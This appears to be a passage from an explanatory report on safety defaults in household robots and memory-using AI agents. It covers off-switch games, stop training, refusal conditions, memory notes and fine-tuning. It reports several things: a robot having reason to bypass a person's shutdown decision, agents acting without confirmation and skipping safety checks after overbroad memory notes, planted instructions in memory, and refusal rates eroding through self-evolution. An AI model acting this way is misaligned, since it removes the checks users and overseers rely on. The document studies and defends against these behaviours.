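The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and shows that a robot can then have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

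| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. The best joint strategy therefore has the assistant make some decisions without the user.

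The robot loses nothing by always asking if the user knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues show that in some games, giving the user some more information or allowing only limited communication makes the robot defer less.

One reply is that the user in this example is better off, so the assistant isn't working against them. That may be good enough for deleting files. With a heavy robot near a child, a family could reasonably give up some average benefit to have a machine that always stops, and the game doesn't account for that preference unless the payoffs include it.

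Another gap matters more for a household robot. In the original game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from their decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A home offers many such sources, such as praise and daily routines.

It also isn't always clear what should count as a request to stop. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with shutdown requests of any kind and requires a system to obey them only in specified circumstances. It also allows a system to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. A family would similarly need to decide whether the robot should obey a visitor or a three-year-old. Obeying too many people would usually do less harm than obeying too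 few, except when the robot is holding something it can't safely hold for long.

### Training a robot model to hold still

A vision-language-action model, a large learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements, has no table of values to correct. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to train such a model to hold still when it is in the middle of a forbidden task.

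The SAFI method reuses demonstrations of the forbidden task. It keeps the camera images and the instruction but replaces the arm movements with commands to hold the arm still and leave the gripper open or closed as it was. The model trains on these altered examples and, with equal weight, on unaltered demonstrations of the tasks it should still do. Training took about 12 minutes per forbidden task.

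The researchers tested SAFI in simulation on 11 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle on a rack. The original model started the forbidden task, and the retrained model then took control early or halfway through. Liu and colleagues call this a takeover, although no person presses a button or is otherwise involved.

Without retraining, the model finished the forbidden task 99.7% of the time. With SAFI, it finished it 1.3% of the time, and the researchers recorded no dropped or fallen objects. On the tasks it was still meant to do, it succeeded in 94.6% of attempts, compared with 95.9% for the original model.

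Several other methods prevented forbidden tasks when the model started from scratch but were less reliable once a task was under way. One trained the model to return its arm to a home position. This stopped almost every attempt to put a bowl on a plate or an item in a basket, even partway through, but it worked less well on other tasks. The model never switched on a forbidden stove when it started from scratch, but when it took control partway through, it switched the stove on in 97.5% of early trials and every later one. When it took control halfway through placing a bottle, it never finished, but 65% of trials involved a drop or fall.

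SAFI had the same weakness when its altered examples came only from the part of a task before the gripper closed. That version refused forbidden tasks at the start but completed them in at least 98.7% of trials once they were under way. Engineers therefore need to test a learned stop in the middle of a chore, while the robot is holding something.

Liu and colleagues also compared SAFI with a scripted hold, a fixed command that tells the arm not to move. The last three rows come from a test that ran twice as long, on four tasks in which the robot was halfway through putting a bowl on a plate.

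| | Scripted hold | SAFI |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement of the held object | 1.3 cm | 3.1 cm |
| Gripper still touching the object at the end | 99% | 97% |
| Longer test: forbidden task completed | 0% | 9.4% |
| Longer test: movement of the bowl | 2.4 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Longer test: gripper still touching the bowl | 100% | 83% |

All of SAFI's completions in the longer test came from one task, in which the bowl started between the plate and a small dish. The model completed it in 37.5% of trials, up from 27.5% at the halfway point. A learned hold can evidently wear off even without further training.

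The comparison somewhat favours the scripted hold, because the researchers included only tasks on which it had already worked. They also used only one type of model and one training run per task, and did not test a physical robot.

### A stop outside the learned system

The scripted hold was steadier because it didn't depend on how the model interpreted the scene. A stop wired outside the learned system has the same advantage, and further training can't weaken it. Unlike a button, SAFI recognises a forbidden task without anyone having to notice and press stop. A robot could use both, with the trained response acting first and the wired stop as an independent backup.

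Holding still is the wrong response if the robot has a pan of hot oil half tipped over a bowl, and cutting the power could let the arm fall, so neither is safe in every situation. Liu and colleagues suggest training other responses, such as putting the object down or withdrawing from contact. The designers of a wired stop have to make the same choice in advance.

A wired stop also doesn't fix the robot that avoids the hall. The button works, but the robot has learned to spend its time where nobody presses it. The robot would be stopped less often, which could look like progress. To find the problem, engineers would have to compare how often the robot chooses each chore before and after a run of stops, and check whether it neglects the rooms where people used to stop it.

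The repair is simple if the robot has logged both the action it chose and the action it executed. Engineers can recalculate its values with the stops marked as forced actions, which returns the hall's value to 10 and preserves everything else the robot has learned. If the log contains only the chosen action and the reward, they can't tell a stop from a failed attempt at tidying. They would have to reset what the robot has learned about the hall and let it relearn.

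## Spoken permission and remembered conversations

Unlike a stop button, which can only interrupt a robot, speech can also persuade it to carry on. Briggs and Scheutz (2015) showed this in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, at the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, it replied that it couldn't because there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot agreed, and it walked when the person gave the command again.

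### Five conditions and a promise

Briggs and Scheutz propose that a robot should accept an instruction only if it meets five conditions:

1. **Knowledge.** The robot knows how to do the task.
2. **Capacity.** It is physically able to do it.
3. **Priority and timing.** It is able to do it now.
4. **Social role.** Its role obliges it to obey this person.
5. **Permissibility.** The task breaks no principle.

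Their software handles the last two with explicit rules. The robot adopts a goal if its role obliges it to and no principle allows it to refuse. The demonstration used a single principle, which lets a robot refuse to do anything that might harm someone, including itself. Under another rule, a step forward counts as potentially harmful if there is no support ahead, unless the robot knows of an exception.

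At the first command, the robot had no information about the edge, so it accepted the goal and started its walking routine, which checks the sonar sensors before moving. The check failed, and the robot stored the fact that there was no support ahead. At the second command, it used that fact to refuse without starting the routine. The promise then added an exception, which changed only the fifth condition.

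| | Before the promise | After the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Support ahead | No | No |
| Obligation to obey this person | Yes | Yes |
| Known exception to the harm rule | None | The person will catch the robot |
| Conclusion about walking forward | Might cause harm | No harm expected |
| Response | Refuses | Walks |

The designers wrote the exception into the rule for cases like this one, so using it isn't an override. It would become an override if the robot kept applying the exception and walked off the same table the next morning with nobody there.

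### What the robot can verify

Under the rules that Briggs and Scheutz describe, the robot accepts the promise without checking whether the person is close enough to catch it, or is even looking at it. A household robot could use its cameras to confirm some assurances, such as that someone is standing in front of it with their arms out or that the stair gate is shut, but it can't confirm that a person will come back before the bath overflows. A careful designer might let the robot take someone's word when a mistake would do little harm, and require evidence from its own sensors when the damage would be permanent.

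An assurance such as "I will catch you" means that the danger has gone, whereas an order to "do it anyway" means that the speaker accepts the danger. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) suggest when a user should be able to insist.

| Robot's reason for refusing | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
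| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It endangers the robot | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

The user would also have to accept liability for the result and show that they have the authority to insist. Slavkovik and colleagues treat danger to others more strictly because bystanders can't consent to a risk as the user can. On the landing, the father could accept a risk to his own shins but not to a toddler at the foot of the stairs. Their answer on illegal and unethical tasks is harder to accept in a home, since many laws and norms exist to protect people other than the user.

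### Who may give permission, and for how long

Briggs and Scheutz gave people two ranks. A supervisor can set ordinary goals, but only an administrator can set certain reserved ones. In a home, any adult might be able to send the robot for the laundry, while only the owner could change how it behaves near the stairs. In Digital Trends' *Before robots get smarter, they must learn to say ‘no’*, a small boy tells a robot to pour hot coffee over his brother, a case where rank matters less than the request itself.

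Permission also covers less than the words might suggest. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank, and the robot tears one off the neighbour's fence. They also imagine a care-home robot that leaves the common room, where it is supposed to stay, because a resident asks it to follow them.

To apply such distinctions later, the robot has to remember who said what. The system in *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (2019) records who gave each command. In one demonstration, it moves when most people ask but refuses a man called Rick, because someone has told it not to take his orders. The robot has to recognise the speaker to do this, which is harder in a noisy kitchen.

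Repeating a request shouldn't count as new permission. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which a Nao robot protested when people told it to knock down a tower of red cans, then gave in after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so it learned nothing from these sessions, but a family could easily learn that repeating a request works.

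The promise at the table justifies one walk, and only while the person is there to catch the robot. A permission therefore has at least four parts: who gave it, what it allows, where it applies and when it ends. A robot that stores the permission as a sentence can lose any of these parts.

### How a remark becomes a rule

Robots that use large language models often keep their memories as text. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes PHILIA, a system that takes its long-term memory from OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. Lasting facts, preferences and instructions go into curated files, and each day's events go into dated notes.

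*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar memory in enough detail to trace how it would handle a single remark. Suppose a robot's default is to ask before it throws anything away. While it is clearing old newspapers from the hall, the mother tells it that it doesn't need to keep asking.

1. **Detection.** A language model decides whether the remark contains personal information worth keeping. It would discard a simple "thank you", but it keeps this.
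2. **Summary.** The model condenses the remark into a short note: "Doesn't want to be asked before things are thrown away." The newspapers and the hall have disappeared.
3. **Storage.** The system looks for the most similar existing note. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them and replaces the old text. Otherwise it adds a new note. An older note about always asking before discarding post could vanish in a merger.
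4. **Retrieval.** Three weeks later, the mother asks the robot to tidy her desk. The system searches for the notes closest in meaning to the request and the scene, and finds this one.
5. **Application.** The model reads the note together with the request, and the robot throws away a pile of letters without asking.

The mother was talking about newspapers, but the robot no longer follows its default at the desk. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of such mistakes. An agent can write a note that is broader than the original remark, or apply a suitably narrow note too broadly.

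If newspapers make up one in ten of the robot's clearing jobs, and it should ask first in all the others, a robot that follows the note exactly will make the first mistake, wrongly skipping the question, in nine jobs out of ten. The same robot would never have made this mistake if the note had included the word "newspapers".

### What memory adds

Designers accept this risk because memory helps. In *M2HRI* (2026), a study of robots driven by language models, long-term memory significantly improved both the robots' recall of past conversations and users' sense that the robots were aware of their preferences.

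Liang, Kruk and colleagues measured the benefit with a framework called PAHF. Its agent asks the user when a request is ambiguous and its memory doesn't help, and it updates its notes when the user corrects a mistake. They tested it on written descriptions of robot tasks in homes and offices, such as fetching the right drink or putting an object in the right place. Language models played 40 users with unusual preferences. The agent first learned those preferences and took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agent learn again and gave it a second test.

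| Version of the agent | Success in the first test | Success after preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, with questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, with corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, with both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% |

In a separate shopping task, PAHF succeeded in 41.3% of cases in the first test and 70.3% in the second, compared with 27.8% and 27.0% without memory.

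On the robot tasks, the version that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory once preferences had changed, but on the shopping task it did much better (56.0% against 27.0%). Its confident notes made requests seem unambiguous, so it rarely asked, even though it was often wrong. Memory can therefore weaken a robot's default of asking questions even when nobody has requested fewer.

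Corrections solve this problem in the researchers' mathematical analysis. If the user corrects the first mistake after each change of preference and the agent updates its notes at once, the number of mistakes grows only with the number of changes. Without corrections, it grows with the number of tasks. But because a correction comes after the mistake, it is good enough when the robot brings a cola to someone who wanted tea, but can't recover the letters once they have gone out with the recycling.

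### Routine requests for fewer checks

Small requests can also accumulate. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary conversations change the memory of OpenClaw agents. They used a language model to help write 70 routine conversations of 24 exchanges each, covering seven patterns of interaction and five kinds of everyday assistance in English and Chinese. In one pattern, the user gradually asks for fewer confirmations on small jobs. They also made four more versions of each conversation, each with a single planted instruction, disguised, for example, as a note from a web page. They ran all 350 conversations three times on each of four models and reset the agent's memory after each conversation.

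Their Harm Score rates the text that a conversation adds to memory. Fixed rules look for wording that weakens the limits on what the agent may do without permission ($A$), widens its use of tools ($T$) or lets it act without checks ($U$). Each gets a severity from 0 to 3, and the score for a file is

$$w \times \frac{A + T + U}{3}.$$

The weight $w$ is 3 for long-term memory and core instructions, 2 for files about the user or the agent's identity, and 1 for short-term notes. In one routine conversation about office work, the agent wrote changes of the highest severity in all three categories into its main memory file, so that file scored $3 \times 9/3 = 9$. The total score is the sum of the scores for all the files that changed.

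Routine conversations scored between 3.90 and 6.66 on average, depending on the model. The most harmful kind of planted instruction raised the average by only 0.12 to 1.06 points. Each planted version also contained the whole routine conversation, so most of the harm evidently came from the routine part. Another 50 conversations, which the researchers based on real users' chats, scored lower but still led to risky notes on all four models.

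The Harm Score measures what the agent wrote, not what it later did. Some of the notes may also have been faithful to what the user said. In the conversation that scored 9, the user explicitly asked the agent to handle similar jobs the same way in future, so the question is whether the agent extended that request too far. To check the score, seven people judged 40 changes to memory. The score flagged 87% of the changes that most of them considered risky, but it also often flagged changes they considered minor.

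Xu and colleagues propose a defence called StateGuard, which checks what an agent has added to its memory after an interaction and reverses any changes that look dangerous. In the most effective version, three other language models vote on each change, using criteria based on the three kinds of harm. This version cut the average Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14, missed 4% to 5% of risky changes, and cost less than half a cent per run. But it also reversed 49% to 61% of harmless changes, which would soon frustrate a family using a household robot. The researchers therefore suggest asking the user to confirm a doubtful change instead of rejecting it.

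These were software agents, not robots, so the results are relevant to a household robot only if it uses the same kind of memory, as PHILIA does.

### From notes to actions

*The Memory Trap* measured the step that the Harm Score leaves out. Liang and colleagues had agents do 20 low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave it new tasks with much higher stakes. In each one, the agent could find a good reason to check with the user if it looked at the situation first.

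The table shows how often five of Anthropic's Claude models acted without asking in 100 simulated everyday tasks, in areas such as housing, welfare and education.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the earlier chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

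The user had never mentioned any of these areas, since all the original chores involved code. The notes also made agents skip optional safety checks they could have run without disturbing anyone. The large differences between models suggest that overgeneralising isn't inevitable, although even Fable 5 acted unsafely more often with notes than without them.

Most of the notes were too broad from the start. For each Claude model, between 69% and 94% of notes contained a standing rule, compared with 15% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In another version of the experiment, the user asked the agent to prioritise speed on the current task. Only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to that task, and the resulting notes also led agents to skip checks. The daughter who tells the laundry robot to hurry up could likewise lead it to skip checks.

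Notes about a user's personality can also change an agent's behaviour. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that true memories of a user being fast, concise or tolerant of risk changed the settings agents chose for their tools. These settings included whether an action needed approval, even when the user had said nothing about approval.

Agents can also weaken their own defaults by remembering their successes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such unintended changes "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let a coding agent summarise useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, then asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the memories to 54.4% with them, although the underlying model had not changed.

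In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for most of 60 rounds and then became much less safe. Shortly before the change, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. A household robot could learn a similar lesson if it skipped a check once and someone thanked it for being quick.

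Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate to 66.9%, still far below its initial rate.

Some stored preferences do not override a default so easily. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether four memory systems could learn how people like an assistant to interact with them. The systems that searched their notes for relevant entries did no better than an agent without memory. A system that kept its memory in files did better but still applied preferences in the wrong contexts. Even when the researchers supplied the right preference, the model's default way of interacting was hard to change. A family's robot could therefore keep asking about trivial things after they have told it to stop, or it could stop asking about something important.

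### Reading, limiting and deleting notes

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) recommends letting users see and delete what an agent remembers. But users may not be able to tell from reading the notes which ones are dangerous. In *The Memory Trap*, notes rated fairly narrow by a language model still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones.

A better test is to run a copy of the robot through the same simulated chores with and without its memory, and count how often it asks before acting. The test needs to include chores where a stored preference should not apply. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, existing tests reward an agent for following preferences but give no credit for correctly declining to follow them.

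**Scope limits** keep the parts of a permission that a summary tends to lose. The mother's remark could become a record with separate fields.

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Speaker | The mother |
| Permission | Throw away without asking |
| Objects | Old newspapers |
| Place | The hall |
| Ends | When today's tidying is finished |
| Source | Her original words, with the time |

Ordinary software can check the note's place and end time before passing it to the language model. If the robot is at the desk, the software leaves the note out, so the model can't overgeneralise from it. This works only if the place and end time are recorded correctly, and a language model will usually have to record them.

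**Expiry dates** suit permissions better than tastes. A preference for tea can stay until someone corrects it, but permission to skip a check should lapse, because a robot that forgets it only has to ask one extra question. A memory that retrieves the records most similar to each request doesn't expire old ones by itself. In one case in *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), such a memory had no way to give outdated records less weight. *STALE* (2026) proposes checking explicitly whether a memory is still valid and archiving it if not.

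The robot can catch an overly broad note by confirming it with the user before acting on it. It could ask, "Should I stop asking about newspapers, or about everything I throw away?" This may irritate someone who has just complained about questions, but the robot would ask only once per rule instead of once per newspaper. The robot should also name the most serious thing the rule would allow, since people may agree to "everything" without realising that this includes their letters.

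**Deletion** has to cover every copy of the mother's remark. The robot may have merged it into another note, recorded it in that day's log and kept the conversation itself. Deleting only the summary could leave the habit in place, because with only transcripts in memory, Sonnet 4.6 acted without asking in about a third of the everyday tasks. If each note records its source, software can find everything that came from the remark. Otherwise, engineers can restore a copy of the memory from before that day, but this also erases everything the family has taught the robot since. Once every trace is gone, the robot should go back to asking by default, because the model's weights never changed.

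Some defaults are too important to depend on notes being accurate. *CAPTURE* (2026) argues for keeping safety constraints where users cannot revise them. PHILIA does part of this by treating memories as background information rather than commands, and by leaving real-time safety checks to software on the robot. Those checks can stop an arm from hitting someone, but they cannot detect that the letters on the desk mattered.

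## Retraining a general robot model on household tasks

Fine-tuning changes the robot's underlying model, whereas a stored note does not. A vision-language-action model uses the same weights for every chore, so training it on one chore can change how the robot does another.

### How a lesson spreads

Most of these models have three parts, as Li, Yin and colleagues explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). A visual encoder turns camera images into numbers, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder converts the result into movements. Developers train the visual and language parts on images and text from the internet, then train the model on robot demonstrations.

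In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model with about 2.7 billion weights, to do chores such as hanging up a cup and folding a towel. For each one-armed chore, they recorded 500 demonstrations by people operating the arm remotely. During fine-tuning, the model received the images and instruction from a recorded moment and predicted the next ten movements. The training software then adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the difference between the predicted movements and the person's. It made 4,000 of these adjustments per chore, each based on 128 recorded moments.

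For a model that assigns probabilities to movements, training tries to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, l),$$

where $a_t$ is the person's movement at moment $t$, $o_t$ is what the robot observed and $l$ is the instruction. π0.5 and its predecessor π0 use a different formula for the same purpose. Either way, the model improves its score by copying the demonstrator more closely, and the score doesn't depend on whether the instruction was safe to follow.

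A policy with only two weights is enough to show how a lesson spreads. Suppose the robot's speed in metres per second is

$$F + E \times s,$$

where $s$ is 1 if stairs are in view and 0 otherwise. With $F = 0.8$ and $E = -0.6$, the robot travels at 0.8 in the downstairs hall and 0.2 near the stairs. The family then demonstrates quick deliveries in the hall at 1.2. There are no stairs in view, so training leaves $E$ alone and raises $F$ to 1.2. Near the stairs, the robot now travels at $1.2 - 0.6 = 0.6$, three times its default speed, although no demonstration included stairs.

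### Safe tasks and their dangerous twins

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot models apply what they learn from safe tasks to dangerous ones. They paired instructions that need nearly the same movements but have different consequences, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop.

On a real Franka Panda arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0 on safe demonstrations only and tested it on five families of tasks. Each family had two safe instructions and one unsafe instruction, with 100 trials per instruction. They then repeated the experiment with a version of π0 also trained on refusals. A soft mannequin stood in for the baby, the power strip had no power and the cigarette was unlit.

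| Task family | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Safe, with refusal training | Unsafe, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Throwing away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
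| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Without refusal training, the robot was almost as likely to complete a dangerous task as a safe one, even though it had never seen a demonstration of the dangerous version. Refusal training nearly eliminated the dangerous completions. The average completion rate for safe tasks stayed steady, but the rates for individual task families changed more. Each of those rates is based on 200 trials, so the decreases for the baby and valuables tasks could be due to chance, but the increase for the cigarette task probably isn't.

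The simulated experiments covered four models and ten pairs of tasks, each pair with a safe and an unsafe instruction. Each model trained on 1,000 safe demonstrations, 100 per task. Chen and colleagues compared an early version of each model with the final one, running each pair up to 300 times, half with each instruction. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. On the task of dropping something harmful into a drinking glass, the completion rate rose from 0% to 34% for π0, 2% to 27% for NORA, 1% to 18% for VLA-Adapter and 0% to 5% for OpenVLA-OFT.

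The final π0 completed 36% of safe tasks and 33% of unsafe ones on average. Most of its failures on the unsafe tasks were not refusals. Chen and colleagues found that in 61% of unsafe runs, π0 reached a point where the harm was about to happen, such as holding an object right at the socket. On the outlet task, it reached this point slightly more often with the unsafe instruction (80%) than with the safe one (78%), so a low completion rate can mean that the robot is clumsy.

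### Whether there was a default to lose

These results show an override only if π0 refused the unsafe tasks before Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it, and they did not test the original model on those tasks. The early versions they tested had already been fine-tuned to some extent, and rarely completed any tasks, safe or unsafe. For example, the early π0 succeeded in only 4% of the safe runs that involved placing something at the stove.

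The closest available measurement comes from Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*. They edited pictures from real robot recordings to create 1,200 hazardous test scenes, such as a knife beside a person's hand or a tap above a full sink, and checked whether 13 robot models would stay still. The released versions of π0 and π0.5 predicted movement in every scene.

This suggests that the models didn't refuse by default, but the test was crude because it counted any movement as unsafe, even if the robot would have backed away from the knife. The versions of π0 and π0.5 tested had already been fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations, so the results don't show how the models behaved before any such training.

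Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on movements can suppress or bypass safety knowledge it already has. They point out that Qwen3-VL-32B, a vision-language model, recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard when they asked it to judge the scenes. But π0 is built on PaliGemma, a different and much smaller model, and Qwen3-VL-32B missed every case of throwing away valuables.

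In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones using only the internal activity of PaliGemma, and did the same for π0.5, which was developed from it. A score of 1 means the classifier always rates a harmful instruction above a harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. When the instruction only implied the harm, the score was 0.99 for PaliGemma and about 0.79 for π0.5. When the instruction stated the harm bluntly, the score fell only from 1.00 to about 0.97.

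Robot training therefore seems to make harmful intent harder to detect inside the model. The evidence is limited to five tasks in one simulated kitchen, and a classifier that only counted words scored almost as well as the one that read PaliGemma's activity. π0.5 may also still contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can't find.

A model that recognises harm may still carry out a harmful request. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of harmful requests in one test set when they were questions about an image, but only 9.7% when they were requests to locate something in the image. If refusals in words don't carry over to pointing at part of a picture, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to arm movements. Karne and Balaji note that the robot models they studied can't decline in words because they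 output only actions.

The most likely explanation is that π0 never had a default of refusing that affected its movements. Fine-tuning made it more capable, and nothing in the model limited that capability to safe tasks. Rollback, which returns a robot to an earlier saved version, can restore a default that the robot has lost. But if π0 never had one, rolling it back would only make it worse at both safe and dangerous tasks.

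A household robot might differ from π0 here, because its manufacturer could train it to refuse before selling it. The robot would then have a real default, and further fine-tuning could erase that default.

### How much robot models forget

Catastrophic forgetting is when fine-tuning a model on new tasks makes it worse at old ones. Zhu and colleagues measured it on real robot arms by teaching π0.5 five one-armed chores in sequence. Copies of the model trained on a single chore averaged 86.9 out of 100, while the model trained on all five in a row averaged 31.4. It still pushed a box well, because that was the last chore it learned, but it scored 20 for stacking bowls and 0 for hanging up a cup. After a sequence of two-armed chores, the model scored 38.3.

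They then added a replay buffer, which stores past examples for reuse in later training. With up to a fifth as many old recordings as new ones, the final average rose to 97.2 in both sequences.

Despite its title, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), reports a resistance to forgetting that also depends on replay. In one set of simulated tasks, π0's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points without replay and hardly changed with it. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 lost 75 points without replay and almost none with it.

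Pretraining lets a model make better use of a few old examples. When the buffer held only 2% of the old data, the pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. π0 also recovered forgotten skills quickly. It regained its best performance on an old task after 6% to 11% of the original training, whereas a small model often needed more training than it had the first time.

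There is some evidence that models can avoid forgetting without replay. Zhu and colleagues cite a simulation study that prevented forgetting by combining small add-ons to the model with reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from its own attempts instead of copying demonstrations. A family that teaches by demonstration wouldn't get that benefit.

Replay also protects less than these results suggest. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained π0 with replay on four sets of simulated tasks, then tested it in familiar and altered scenes. They altered the scenes by changing the lighting, camera angle, background, object arrangement, instruction wording or the arm's starting position, or by adding sensor noise. In familiar scenes, success on old tasks fell by less than 3 points on average and sometimes improved. In altered scenes, it fell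 by 16 to 48 points, often to almost nothing after one or two new tasks.

Ruiz and colleagues tested only one model, with a single training run for each set of tasks. Still, homes change all the time, and a robot that slows for the stairs in daylight needs to do the same at night with a coat over the banister.

All three studies measured whether the robot could still complete a task, but not whether it would still refuse one or keep to a speed limit. It is therefore still unknown how easily a robot model loses such defaults.

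Robot training can also damage abilities that aren't about movement. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found that PaliGemma scored 53.8 on a test of questions about pictures, while π0.5 scored 8.2. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-VL model's score on the POPE test fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training only on robot data. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture, so a model that guessed would score far higher than 0.04%. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, so its score doesn't show whether it could still recognise the objects.

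### Protecting defaults and what it costs

The two-weight policy shows how the main protections differ. In the last row, the penalty for changing a weight counts as much as the error in copying the demonstrations.

| Training | Speed in the hall | Speed near the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall demonstrations only | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Hall demonstrations and old examples from the stairs | 1.2 | 0.2 |
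| Frozen weights with an add-on | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| The same model after removing the add-on | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Hall demonstrations with a penalty for change | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing in old examples gives the best result here because they show the robot how to behave near the stairs. Training can then satisfy both lessons by lowering $E$ to −1.0. This requires storing the old examples and training for longer. Zhu and colleagues needed 5,000 steps for each later chore instead of 4,000. Storing a tenth as many examples worked nearly as well. The model learned new chores less well when half of its training used old examples.

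The old examples also have to cover the default, such as slowing down near stairs. Recordings of the robot folding towels won't preserve that behaviour, and the results from altered scenes suggest including stairs in different light and with different clutter. Not every mixture works. In *TwinBrainVLA*, adding an equal amount of general question-and-answer data about images did not prevent the loss of visual understanding.

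A penalty for change limits the damage by limiting the learning. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i I_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

to the training error. Each weight $\theta_i$ has an importance $I_i$, which reflects how much the old tasks depend on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method has to store an old value and an importance for every weight, which is a lot for a model with billions of them.

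The protection helped little when Liu, Kim and colleagues tried it. π0 still lost 61 points on the tasks where it had lost 70 without protection. GR00T lost 77 points instead of 75, and its success on newly learned tasks fell from 96% to 83%.

Freezing the original weights and training a small add-on keeps the old model intact. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A block of 2,048 by 2,048 weights contains about 4.2 million numbers, but LoRA can represent a change to the whole block with two thin blocks that together contain 65,536 numbers, less than 2% as many.

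The add-on still changes the robot's behaviour while it is attached. Three of the four models in *HazardArena* used LoRA, and they completed more dangerous tasks as they improved, just as π0 did. The add-on's main advantage is that engineers can remove it, unless they have merged it into the original weights without keeping a copy.

A small add-on such as LoRA may also be too limited to teach a model to move a robot. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by describing movements in ordinary words. The training data then looks more like the text the model was already trained on, so LoRA is enough and the model keeps its general understanding. Freezing the whole vision-language model and training only a separate action module protects that understanding better, but Aissi and colleagues note that the model then can't fully adapt to controlling a robot.

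Their own method repairs the damage afterwards by blending the robot model with the original vision-language model. It divides the difference between the two sets of weights into many components and learns how much of each to keep. The blended π0.5 scored 48.7 on picture questions, up from 8.2, and still completed about 90% of its simulated robot tasks. Simply averaging the two models reduced robot success to zero. The blend restores the ability to answer questions, but a robot that can describe a hazard may still carry out the dangerous instruction.

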